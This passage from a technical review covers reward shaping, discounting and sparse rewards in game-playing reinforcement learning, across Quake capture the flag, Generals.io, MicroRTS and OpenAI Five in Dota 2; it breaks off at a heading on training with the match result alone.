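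A table of 13 numbers also limits what an agent can learn to value. Picking up a flag earns the same reward whether the team is three captures ahead or one behind with ten seconds left. Guarding a doorway earns no direct reward because it is not an event on the list. The agent's value function can still learn that guarding leads to fewer enemy captures, but only if those captures would come soon enough that discounting does not make them negligible.

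### How far the discount factor explains the failure

All versions of the agent used a discount factor of 0.99. At 15 steps a second, the match result is discounted to 22% of its value ten seconds before the end, 1% half a minute before and 0.01% a minute before. The agent rewarded only for the result therefore had a usable reward for about the last half minute of a five-minute match, when the result may already have been settled.

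The events in the table fit this short horizon much better. A capture 20 seconds away keeps about 5% of its value, and the pick-up before it keeps more because it comes sooner. Part of what the outer level learned may be a correction for the discount factor. An agent with this horizon needs a separate penalty for each enemy capture, because the defeat it may lead to is discounted to almost nothing.

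A higher discount factor alone would probably not have enabled the outcome-only agent to learn. Most matches between untrained players should end in a 0–0 draw, which gives no reward under any discount factor. This agent also trained only against itself, without the population or the tuned hyperparameters. Jaderberg and colleagues did not test the outcome reward with a population or with a higher discount factor, so their result does not show that learning from this reward must fail in capture the flag.

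Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, successfully trained an agent with an outcome reward in another long game. In Generals.io, a real-time strategy game on a grid, two players expand their territory and search for each other's base. Self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, the result would count for only 0.07% of its full value at the first turn, but Straka and colleagues used a factor of 1, so the result counts fully at every turn. Their agent came first in ten weekly rankings in a row and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

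The Generals.io agent still needed help to find its first wins. Untrained agents rarely captured a base at the normal distance, so training began with the bases two to six cells apart. The distance grew each time the agent could win 60% of its games against a player that moved at random. Generals.io is also easier than Quake in some ways, because the agent reads the board directly rather than from pixels, has no teammate and plays much shorter matches.

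Straka and colleagues also measured what shaping would have added. They trained four agents with a potential-based reward for having more land and troops than the opponent, and four without it. The agents with shaping led by about 150 Elo points on average after a day of training and by about 90 after two days, when two of the four pairs were level.

### Later work on learned rewards

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats methods with an inner and an outer level as a separate category of reward shaping. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), Liu, Lever and colleagues applied population-based training to simulated football with two players on each side. A match lasts up to 900 steps and ends with the first goal, so the reward for scoring is also an outcome reward. Liu and colleagues added two dense rewards, one for moving towards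 the ball and one for sending the ball towards the opponents' goal. The outer level adjusted the weight of each reward, as in FTW, and in one version it also gave each reward its own discount factor.

In that version, the discount factors for scoring and conceding rose during training, while the one for running to the ball fell. The agents therefore came to plan further ahead for goals than for reaching the ball, which a single discount factor does not allow. They learned faster than comparable agents with one discount factor but ended slightly weaker against a fixed set of test teams. The shaping weights changed in a similar order to FTW's. The penalty for conceding shrank almost to zero at first, then grew again late in training, after the agents had learned to score. Players with the ball always dribbled alone at first and later passed to their teammate. As with FTW, none of the comparisons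 kept the shaping weights fixed, so it is unknown how much adjusting them contributed to the improvement.

*Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method on a much smaller scale, with eight agents playing one-against-one matches of the shooter Doom on a single machine. The agents earned rewards for kills and new weapons and penalties for dying and losing armour, and the outer level adjusted the weights of these rewards and penalties to win matches. The best of these agents played 100 matches against an agent trained on scripted opponents, winning 78, losing 3 and drawing 19. This result mainly shows the advantage of training against other learners, since both agents had tuned rewards. The agents trained on scripted opponents soon won every match, so match results no longer distinguished better weights from worse ones, and Petrenko and colleagues had to use the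 number of kills as the outer goal instead.

A newer approach, *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026), needs no list of events. It trains a neural network to give a reward at every step, so that episodes ranked by their total rewards fall in the same order as under the game's own sparse reward. Agents train on the network's rewards, the network learns from their new episodes, and the cycle repeats. Abboud and Gal prove that if actions have no random effects and the two rewards rank every possible episode identically, each player's best replies and the Nash equilibria stay the same.

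In a game with only wins and losses, this condition requires all wins to have the same total reward and all losses the same lower one, so a 5–0 win may not earn more than a 1–0 win. FTW's tables do not meet it, since they give a reward for each capture, and the agents' success shows that a reward can be useful without this guarantee. A trained network will not meet it exactly either. In Abboud and Gal's experiments on finding paths across a grid, the learned reward sped up training, but agents that explored too little sometimes moved back and forth in cycles, which the network then rewarded. More exploration reduced the problem.

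## MicroRTS: practising on shaped rewards, then playing to win

Jaderberg and colleagues' Quake agents earned rewards for game events throughout their training. An alternative is to use such rewards only early in training and then train the agent on the reward for winning. Researchers have tried several versions of this in MicroRTS, a small strategy game that Ontañón introduced for research in 2013.

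Each side usually starts with a base and at least one worker on a grid. Workers harvest resources, carry them to the base and build barracks, which produce light, heavy and ranged combat units. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) contrasts MicroRTS with StarCraft II, where a worker sent to a resource keeps harvesting by itself. In MicroRTS, the player has to order every step, such as moving one cell north or harvesting from the cell to the east. An untrained player must therefore give a long run of sensible orders before it can produce its first combat unit.

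An order consists of eight numbers. On a map of h × w cells, they are the cell of the unit that should act, the type of action, four directions (for moving, harvesting, returning a resource and producing), the type of unit to produce and the cell to attack. The number of combinations is

hw × 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 6 × hw = 9,216(hw)²,

or about 92 million on a 10 × 10 map. Many of these are duplicates, because an order to move ignores the numbers for producing and attacking. Counting only the numbers that each type of action uses leaves 13,700 different orders, and nearly all of those are invalid because they address empty cells. The learning programs choose each of the eight numbers separately, so the network needs fewer than 240 outputs instead of 92 million. This makes the computation manageable, but a random order is still very unlikely to do anything.

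### Masking invalid actions

The program contains the game's rules, so it can rule out invalid orders before the player chooses. In the method Huang and Ontañón (2020) describe in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, the policy network gives each action a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Four actions with equal scores each have a probability of 0.25. If the third is invalid, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33, and the next update does not adjust the invalid action's score.

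Huang and Ontañón tested masks on a simple task in which the player earned one point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it home. The masks covered only the choice of unit and of attack target. They compared the masks with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid order. The table gives averages over four training runs, and its last column shows the best of the four penalties.

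| Map | Chance that a random cell holds a usable unit | Score with masks | Best score with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 40 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40 | 1 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.35% | 40 | 0.5 |

With masks, the players found their first reward within the first 0.1% of training on every map. Without masks, the first reward took 5 to 70 times as long. Players without masks found a reward even on the largest map, but they failed because they could not earn rewards often enough to learn from them. With the largest penalty, players on the smallest map learned to stop addressing invalid units but never harvested anything.

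Masking invalid orders does not change the reward. It also does not change the best policy, because the game ignores those orders anyway and the player can always choose to do nothing. However, the player comes to depend on the masks. When Huang and Ontañón removed them after training, the score on the largest map fell from 40 to 17.

In the full game, players learn only with action masks. Goodfriend (2024), in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*, reports that Huang and colleagues' players won 82% of their matches with masks and none without. Masking the type of action but not its direction or target had little effect.

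### Two agents in one match

Masks alone do not solve the sparse-reward problem. With masks in place, a player that earned a reward only for producing combat units still produced practically none. In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón therefore trained two agents together:

1. The auxiliary agent learns from a shaped reward, which also pays for steps such as harvesting. The main agent learns only from the sparse reward.
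2. Both agents control the same side. At each step, the program picks one of them at random to choose the action, and at first it picks the auxiliary agent 95% of the time.
3. Both agents learn from the same recorded play, each using its own reward.
4. After a set number of steps, the auxiliary agent's share begins to fall in a straight line, usually to zero.
5. By then the main agent plays alone and continues to learn from the sparse reward.

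Suppose the auxiliary agent has learned to harvest and build barracks, and it produces a combat unit. The main agent receives a point for the unit and nothing for the harvesting. Its updates make all the actions that led to the unit more likely, including the harvesting, because they helped to earn that point. The shaped reward affects which situations the main agent encounters, but is never used to judge whether one of its actions is better than another.

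Huang and Ontañón tried three schedules. The short one kept the share at 95% for 800,000 steps, then reduced it to zero over the next million. The long one did the same over two million and then seven million steps. In the mixed schedule, the share fell from 95% to 50% and stayed there, so the final player combined both agents.

### Learning from another agent's moves

The policy-gradient formula assumes that the learning policy played the match itself. When another policy chose the actions, the formula needs a correction. For each action, let

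ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ),

where π is the policy that is learning and π_b is the one that chose the action. An action that the auxiliary agent takes 40% of the time and the main agent would take 2% of the time has a ratio of 0.05.

The exact correction multiplies the ratios of all the steps in the match. This keeps the estimate right on average but makes it extremely noisy. If every ratio in a 200-step match is 1.1, the product is about 190 million, and if every ratio is 0.9, it is less than a billionth. Huang and Ontañón instead used one ratio per step and limited it as PPO does. The agent maximises the sum of

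min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ)Aₜ),

where Aₜ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the player's usual choice, and clip(ρₜ) keeps the ratio between 0.9 and 1.1.

For the action with a ratio of 0.05, a positive advantage A gives min(0.05A, 0.9A), or 0.05A. The main agent makes the action more likely, but with only a twentieth of the usual weight, which grows as the action's probability rises. If the advantage is negative, the smaller term is 0.9A. This term doesn't depend on the main agent's policy, so it doesn't change the policy. That is sensible because the agent already hardly ever takes this action.

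Some bias remains because the ratio corrects for how often the main agent would choose the action, but not for how often it would have reached that situation without help.

### When updates without reward do harm

Some main agents failed to learn even with guidance, which Huang and Ontañón again blamed on too many updates from play without reward.

In such a batch, small errors in the value function keep the advantages from being exactly zero. The program then divides the advantages by their standard deviation, a common way to keep updates at a steady size. Errors of a thousandth of a point can therefore change the policy as much as real rewards would. Huang and Ontañón do not specifically identify this step as the cause, but it would explain why updates that carry no information can do so much damage.

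Enough arbitrary pushes can leave a policy with low entropy, so it chooses the same action almost every time. An even choice among four actions has an entropy of 2 bits, while a policy that picks one action 97% of the time and the others 1% each has 0.24 bits. This is hard to undo with guidance, because the weight of each update depends on the main agent's own probability for the action. If that probability falls from 2% to 0.02%, a successful demonstration by the auxiliary agent counts for a hundredth as much.

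Huang and Ontañón compared a run that followed their rule of skipping updates on batches without reward with one that did not. The run without the rule failed, and its entropy was lower at around 500,000 steps. That fits their explanation, although a single pair of runs cannot show whether the low entropy caused the failure. In Generals.io, Straka and colleagues also discard some data, but they do so to reduce computation. They train only on the samples with the highest advantages, which halves the computation needed for each training iteration.

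### Results on three tasks

Huang and Ontañón tested the method on a 10 × 10 map with three tasks:

- **Attacking.** The player earns a point for each valid attack on an enemy that stays where it is. The shaped reward adds points for getting closer to the enemy base. Apart from a missing discount factor, this addition has the potential-based form.
- **Producing combat units.** The player earns a point per unit. The shaped reward gives 7 points per unit and 1 point each for harvesting a resource, returning it and constructing a building.
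- **Beating a random enemy.** The player receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward gives 5 points for a win, 7 for each combat unit, and smaller amounts for harvesting, attacks, workers, buildings and approaching the enemy.

The table shows the average sparse reward per round over ten training runs, followed by the spread between the runs.

| Training | Attacking | Combat units | Random enemy |
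|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 3.30 ± 5.04 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Sparse reward, skipping | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 ± 0.00 | 9.57 ± 0.30 | 0.08 ± 0.17 |
| Guidance, short | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 2.95 ± 4.48 | −0.06 ± 0.04 |
| Guidance, short, skipping | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.48 ± 0.51 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Guidance, long | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 8.31 ± 2.62 | 0.11 ± 0.35 |
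| Guidance, long, skipping | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 6.96 ± 4.04 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
| Guidance, mixed | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.67 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.37 |
| Guidance, mixed, skipping | 10.67 ± 0.12 | 9.36 ± 0.35 | 0.30 ± 0.42 |

The large spreads come from runs that failed completely. Three runs at 11 and seven at zero would give exactly the 3.30 ± 5.04 in the first row. The 2.95 ± 4.48 for short guidance on combat units is also close to what three successful runs and seven failures would give. A single agent trained this way turns out either good or useless, so the average is a poor guide to how it will perform.

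Skipping updates made short guidance work on the combat-units task but made long guidance less reliable there. It also eliminated the few successes that sparse-reward agents had in the attacking task. Under this rule, an agent that almost never finds a reward skips almost every update, so its behaviour stays close to random. Huang and Ontañón call the results of skipping updates inconclusive.

The clearest gain over shaping is against the random enemy. The guided method scored 0.52, meaning its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 52 percentage points, compared with 8 points for shaping. With ten runs each, a difference this large is unlikely to be luck, although 0.52 is the best score among six guided versions. The score is still modest, because the opponent chose its actions at random, with a preference for attacking and harvesting. The method has not yet been shown to work against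 an opponent that plans.

### Harvesting first, fighting later

When the task was to produce combat units, agents trained with guidance and with shaping scored nearly the same but played differently. Those trained on the shaped reward harvested every resource on the map before they produced any units. In one recorded game, such an agent had three combat units after 1,410 time steps, while a guided one had them after 890. Nobody attacked in this task, so the delay did no harm. In a real match, the agent trained on the shaped reward would have had no army for most of that time.

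Huang and Ontañón think the agents learned to harvest first because those points were the easiest to find, and looked for other rewards only when the resources ran out. The shaped reward doesn't favour this order, because producing a combat unit earns seven points at any stage of the game, and discounting makes earlier points worth more. The agents were probably losing shaped reward as well by never leaving the decent routine that shaping had helped them find.

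Guided agents could inherit the auxiliary agent's habit of harvesting first. On the long schedule, they kept it. On the short schedule, the main agent's score fell between one and two million steps as it abandoned that routine, then recovered once it had learned to harvest and produce units at the same time. But the short schedule failed against the random enemy, apparently because the main agent needed longer guidance. The right schedule therefore depends on the task and, like shaping weights, has to be found by experiment.

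Against the random enemy, agents trained on the shaped reward learned various styles of play. One built workers, barracks and an army, attacked now and then, and had not won after 6,000 time steps. Guided agents with the long schedule and skipping nearly always learned a worker rush, in which the workers attack immediately. One of these agents was about to win after 440 time steps.

### More shaped reward without more wins

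The same problem appeared a year later at a larger scale. Huang and colleagues trained agents for 300 million steps on a shaped reward in the full game, mostly against CoacAI, the hand-written program that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition. Across four runs with different random seeds, the agents collected nearly the same total shaped reward, but their win-loss records differed drastically.

One comparison tested a network that chooses orders for the units one after another against a design called GridNet, which chooses an order for every cell of the map at once. The GridNet agents built more barracks, produced more combat units and learned to harvest with three workers, which earned them much more shaped reward. However, their record of wins and losses was about the same as that of the other agents.

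This is less surprising given that, in the reward *Action Guidance* used against the random enemy, a single combat unit was worth more than winning the match. Later designers gave winning more weight, including Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*.

| Reward function | Win | Combat unit | Harvest | Units worth as much as a win |
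|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Action Guidance* | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Leenders and colleagues | 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 |

Discounting further shrinks the reward for winning. The first two reward functions used a discount factor of 0.99, so a 10-point win 500 steps away is worth less than 0.07 points now, while constructing a building earns 0.2 points immediately. For most of the match, an agent with these rewards is in effect learning to run an economy and an army, and it wins if that happens to be enough.

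Training on shaped rewards was often enough to win. The best agent of Huang and colleagues won 91% of its matches against 13 other programs on one map, after 63 hours of training on a single machine with one graphics processor (GPU). But they chose the agents for this evaluation by their record of wins and losses, which partly made up for what the shaped reward had failed to teach. This was a very small version of the selection that Jaderberg and colleagues carried out among 30 agents, as there were only four runs to choose from.

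### Changing the reward on a schedule

Goodfriend's agent, RAISocketAI, won the 2023 MicroRTS competition. It was the first winner trained by deep reinforcement learning; hand-written programs had won most of the five previous competitions. Goodfriend trained a single agent and changed its reward during training from shaped to win-or-lose.

RAISocketAI has three value functions, one for each of three rewards: a shaped reward similar to that of Huang and colleagues, the match result, and the difference between what the two sides' units cost. Each value function gives its own estimate of an action's advantage, and the policy learns from a weighted sum of the three. The weights changed over the first 300 million steps:

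| Steps | Shaped reward | Match result | Cost of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 90 million | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Next 60 million | falling | rising | rising |
| Next 30 million | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Next 60 million | 0 | rising | falling |
| Last 60 million | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Suppose a worker stops harvesting to attack, and this has an advantage of −0.5 for the shaped reward, +0.3 for the match result and 0 for the cost of units. At the start, the weighted sum is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.01 × 0.3, or about −0.4, so the agent learns to keep harvesting. At the end, it is 0.99 × 0.3, or about +0.3, so the agent learns to attack.

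Separate value functions have two advantages over a single one for the mixed reward. First, the match result can have its own discount factor, here 0.999 compared with 0.99 for the shaped reward, so a win 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value. Second, the value function for the match result can start learning at the first step, while its weight in the policy is still only 0.01. By the time the policy depends on it, this value function has had 90 million steps to learn which positions lead to a win, whereas an agent that starts with the match result alone has to learn that while also learning how to play.

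After training on this schedule, the agent won 91% of its matches against the programs in Huang and colleagues' test, but only 20% against CoacAI. Goodfriend then trained it further against CoacAI and Mayari, the 2021 winner, at first with shaped rewards and then mainly on the match result. After that, it won about 90% of its matches against each. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the schedule, because the opponents changed along with the reward and Goodfriend did not train a fixed-reward version for comparison.

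For each of three maps, Goodfriend trained an agent further on that map alone. These agents were first rewarded for the match result, then for a mixture that gave the shaped reward a weight of 0.4, and then for the match result again. On a large map with distant resources, the win rate rose from below 10% to above 90%. Shaping was useful again whenever the agent faced a map it seldom won on. Goodfriend reports that the winner of the first Lux AI contest, which used a similar strategy game and ran on the competition site Kaggle, had also trained with shaped rewards on a small map and with the match result on larger ones.

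In the competition, RAISocketAI won 72% of its matches, the best result of any entry. Two programs included only for comparison had higher win rates, Mayari with 82% and another with 76%, although RAISocketAI beat both more often than it lost to them. It did unusually badly in some matches, probably because the competition's computers were too slow for its networks. Without those matches, its win rate would have been 84%.

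### The largest map

RAISocketAI took 70 GPU-days to train, equivalent to 70 days on one graphics processor. It spent 19 of those on the largest map, where it won only 34% of its competition matches. Matches there last about 3,500 steps, compared with about 925 on the next largest map. Rushing works on the other maps but not well on this one, where a player does better to build up an army before attacking.

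After the competition, Goodfriend tried training agents without shaped rewards. The agents first learned to copy strong hand-written programs, while their value functions learned to predict who would win. They then trained on the match result alone. Copying gave a win rate of 71% against four standard opponents, and further training raised it to 88%, about as good as RAISocketAI. This method saved Goodfriend the work of designing a reward but no computing time, since the two stages took 72 GPU-days.

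On the largest map, training on the match result made the agent trained by imitation worse. Its win rate fell from 56% to 48%, and it no longer beat CoacAI, as it occasionally had before. The likely reason is that it is hard to work out which of thousands of orders to many units decided a match. Discounting is not the main reason, because Goodfriend had raised the discount factor to 0.99983, at which a result 3,500 steps away keeps 55% of its value. The agent also had plenty of wins to learn from, since it won 40 to 50% of its training matches at the start. Goodfriend suggests penalising the agent for moving too far from its starting policy, which would at least preserve what it had learned by imitation.

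For comparison, the Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues, which learned from the match result without imitating other players, trained for seven days on four GPUs, or 28 GPU-days. The games and processors differ, so these figures do not show which method needs less computation.

### Commands that changed nothing

Hand-written programs still compete in MicroRTS. TMA, the 2024 winner, chooses among four scripts by fixed rules and does not learn. But RAISocketAI remained the strongest of the twelve opponents that Leenders and colleagues used in October 2026.

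They trained an agent to follow commands while it played to win. The 16 commands are divided into four groups, covering the economy, the type of army, the army's position and the use of workers. A second program, the strategist, picks one command from each group according to which combinations have won before. The agent receives the game reward in the last row of the weights table, along with separate rewards for carrying out the commands. The reward for a command gets more weight if the agent succeeds at it less than 80% of the time, and less weight if it succeeds more often.

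Against RAISocketAI, this agent won 34% of the matches that had a winner, while a comparable agent without commands won 1%. It also did much better than that agent against two other strong opponents. However, these results come from one map and one training run per method. An agent that kept the same four commands throughout the match did about as well, so the gain did not come from choosing commands during play.

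By the end of training, the agent had reached or nearly reached the 80% target for every command. To test whether the commands affected its play, Leenders and colleagues stopped training, let the agent play to the middle of a match, and compared what it did next under different commands. It built only heavy units when told to build them, and none otherwise. When told to attack, it did not move its army forward. On a scale from 0 at its own base to 1 at the enemy's, the army's average position was 0.463 under the command to attack and 0.469 under the command to defend. The command to harass the enemy with workers had no measurable effect either.

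The agent had met its target for attacking because the program gave that command only when an army already existed, and by then the army often advanced anyway. The agent was being rewarded for what it would have done without the command. Leenders and colleagues propose measuring success during training as they did in their test, by comparing play under different commands from the same position.

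## Dota 2: a dense reward designed by hand for five-player teams

Goodfriend's MicroRTS agent trained first with shaped rewards and then with the match result. OpenAI Five, which learned Dota 2 between June 2018 and April 2019, kept nearly the same hand-designed reward throughout. Its designers changed how much the five players on a team shared that reward and how far ahead the agents counted future rewards as training went on.

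Each player in Dota 2 controls one character, a hero. Small computer-controlled fighters called creeps walk towards the enemy base along three lanes. Heroes get stronger with the gold and experience they earn by killing creeps and enemy heroes. Towers and barracks protect each base, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's main building, the ancient.

### Ten months of self-play

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a hero makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute match, with on average between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions at each. Five copies of the same neural network control a team's five heroes. The network learned by PPO, playing 80% of its matches against its current self and 20% against earlier versions.

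Training ran for 180 days over ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.) OpenAI (2019) estimated that this gave the system about 45,000 years of play, roughly 10,000 times as much as each of the Quake agents had. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, two games to none in a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of its 117 heroes. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although the human players abandoned 3,140 of those games.

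Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game. Training took about two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, and Rerun won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

### What the reward pays for

Members of the team who knew the game wrote the reward at the start of the project and later made only small changes. It pays for things that human players generally agree are good. These are its main entries:

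| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the ancient from full health to zero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | That hero |
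| Earning 100 gold | 0.6 | That hero |
| Earning 100 experience | 0.2 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Striking the killing blow on a creep | −0.16 | That hero |

The reward penalizes kills because they also bring gold and experience, which it counts separately, and the designers thought the total was too high. Even with the penalty, killing a creep is worth about 0.4 points. Heroes receive two thirds of the points for a building gradually as it loses health and the rest when it falls, so an attack earns points before it succeeds.

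The courier is a unit that carries items to the heroes. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that in August 2018 a single courier that could die replaced five invulnerable ones, so the penalty for a courier's death could not have mattered before then.

Two further rules apply to the whole table. The first subtracts the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so the two teams' totals add up to zero. OpenAI (2018) explained that without this rule, the agents might find situations in which both teams gain. If the teams left each other alone and every hero earned 1,000 gold, each hero would collect 6 points, more than the reward for winning. After the subtraction, each gets zero, and a team benefits from gold only if it earns more than its opponent.

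The second rule multiplies every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T/10),

where T is the time since the start of the match in minutes. Heroes grow so much stronger during a match that one who struggled to kill a single creep early on can later kill many with one stroke. The late game therefore produces far more reward, and without a correction the learning algorithm would concentrate on it and neglect the opening. The factor is 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.36 after twenty and 0.1 after 45. A barracks that is worth 6 points at the start is worth 0.6 at the end of a typical match, when a win is still worth 5. The rule thus also makes winning count for more as the match goes on.

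### Team spirit

Berner and colleagues set the balance between individual and shared rewards with a number τ between 0 and 1, the team spirit. If hero i earns ρᵢ by the table and the team's mean is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose hero B draws the enemy's attention and dies, which lets its teammates win the fight. The mean of the five rewards is 1.

| Hero | Own reward (τ = 0) | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 |
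|---|---|---|---|
| A, makes the kills | 4 | 3.1 | 1 |
| B, dies | −1 | −0.4 | 1 |
| C, helps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D, helps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E, elsewhere | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

The team's total is 5 in every column. If nobody would have earned anything without the sacrifice, B gains from it only when the team spirit, τ, is above 0.5. Gershgorn (2018) reported in *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* that agents with a low team spirit behaved selfishly and stole kills from one another. When the designers raised the team spirit, the agents began to save one another and fight together.

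Team spirit also changes what the heroes aim for. It leaves the team entries in the table unchanged, because all five heroes already receive the same amount, but reduces the reward a hero receives for its own gold to a fraction 1 − 0.8τ of its original value. At τ = 0, a hero gets the same reward for 375 gold as for one of the cheaper towers. At τ = 1, it needs 1,875 gold for that reward, so attacking buildings becomes more attractive compared with gathering gold alone.

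The designers started low because sharing adds noise: a hero receives rewards for things its teammates did. Suppose an action affects only the hero's own reward, and the five rewards vary independently and by the same amount. The number of matches needed to detect the action's effect, compared with τ = 0, is then

1 + 4 × (0.2τ)² / (1 − 0.8τ)².

This comes to 1.02 at τ = 0.3, 1.8 at τ = 0.8 and 5 at τ = 1. A little sharing barely increases it, and most of the increase comes between τ = 0.8 and τ = 1. Real teammates' rewards are not independent, so these numbers are only a guide.

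OpenAI Five's team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1 during training. Small-scale tests support starting low. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and the version that beat OG scores 254. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. Agents improved fastest with no team spirit up to a rating of about 125, and with a value of 0.5 on the way to 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later, since it matches the real goal, but they did not test this, and Rerun overtook OpenAI Five with a team spirit of only 0.8.

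Rerun had a problem that may be connected to its lower team spirit. Its heroes' skill declined once they began to use the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, where either team can pick it up. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the item, the agents' skill kept improving. OpenAI Five had received the Rapier after its team spirit reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that when heroes share less of their reward, an item that changes hands makes each hero's reward too erratic for the value function to learn.

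### From a one-minute to a fourteen-minute horizon

The designers also raised the discount factor γ during training. They describe it by its horizon,

H = 0.133 / (1 − γ) seconds,

where 0.133 seconds is the time between decisions. OpenAI Five started with a horizon of 60 seconds and ended with 840. The table shows how much a win counts at two points in a 45-minute match.

| Horizon | Discount factor | Weight at the start | Weight ten minutes before the end |
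|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00005 |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 0.0000003 | 0.04 |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 0.0006 | 0.19 |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

With the shortest horizon, the reward for winning hardly affects play until the last few minutes, and the agent learns mainly from gold, fights and buildings. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) explain in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* that the high final value was meant to favour destroying towers and winning over quick gains from gold and kills.

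OpenAI Five used generalized advantage estimation with λ = 0.95, which by itself covers only about the next 20 decisions, or less than three seconds. A longer horizon therefore depends on a good value function, but the value function's predictions are still poor early in training.

Berner and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon by continuing to train an agent, first trained at 180 seconds, with different horizons. Longer horizons gave a higher win rate against the original agent, up to the longest they tried, between six and twelve minutes, though each increase helped less than the one before. They conclude that the algorithm can assign credit over that length of time. However, Rerun never went beyond 360 seconds and still overtook OpenAI Five, so they count the last increase, from 360 to 840 seconds, among the changes that turned out not to matter.

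Direct evidence of planning covers far less than fourteen minutes. Raiman and colleagues trained small networks to predict, from the agent's internal memory, which buildings a hero would soon help to destroy. They found signs of plans 30 to 90 seconds before the heroes carried them out, which is still far longer than three seconds.

### Where the reward and winning come apart

Berner and colleagues based their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, but they say that its guarantees do not apply to their reward. Some parts of the reward come close to the form that potential-based shaping requires. For example, a hero that loses health and then recovers it gains no reward overall, apart from the effects of discounting and the time factor. The gold reward does not fit this form, because a hero keeps the points for gold it later spends or loses, and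 nothing cancels those points at the end of the match.

The reward could therefore favour delaying a win. Suppose a team can destroy the enemy's ancient after 20 minutes. With the time factor, each hero would receive 6.8 points, 5 for the win and 1.8 for the ancient. If the team instead waits ten minutes, while each hero earns 300 more gold and 300 more experience per minute than its opponents, the return at a horizon of 840 seconds is about 8.0. Waiting is therefore better if the team is still certain to win. Without the time factor, the return would be 22 points for waiting and 10 for winning immediately.

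There is no sign that OpenAI Five learned to do this. It beat OG in 38 and 21 minutes, and OpenAI observed early on that its heroes gave up gold to attack towers together. Self-play may have helped, because an opponent with ten more minutes can use them to recover.

An agent could win more often without earning noticeably more shaped reward. While investigating a fault, a team member replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one but earned about the same shaped reward. Berner and colleagues believe training had not found this improvement because the reward was so similar. They do not know why zeros helped, since random changes to the same numbers always made the agent worse.

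The reward may also have been too coarse in places. In a Reddit question session that nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team, opened in April 2019, a colleague said the agents had not learned to destroy the melee barracks before the ranged barracks. The reward table gives 6 points for either. The colleague acknowledged that the agents might be right and the humans wrong, or that a bug might be the cause.

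Other problems arose because the agents were poor at maximizing the reward. At one stage all five heroes stayed together in one lane and fought any opponents who came. This earned a high reward at first, but it gave up the resources in the other two lanes. The designers responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and subtracting 0.15 points for every second a hero spent in the wrong lane, though this made little difference in a later test.

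The dense reward also left some events as hard to find as before. Every hero on the team earned 5 points for the Aegis, a prize guarded by a powerful creature called Roshan. Early in training, the heroes could not beat Roshan and learned to stay away, and they still avoided it once they were strong enough to win. The designers gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training match so that beginners sometimes succeeded.

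Mistakes in the reward generally did little harm. OpenAI Five was already beating amateur teams when its programmers found a bug that heavily penalised heroes for reaching level 25. But nobody tested the reward's entries one at a time, so it is unknown which ones the agent needed.

### Training on the result alone

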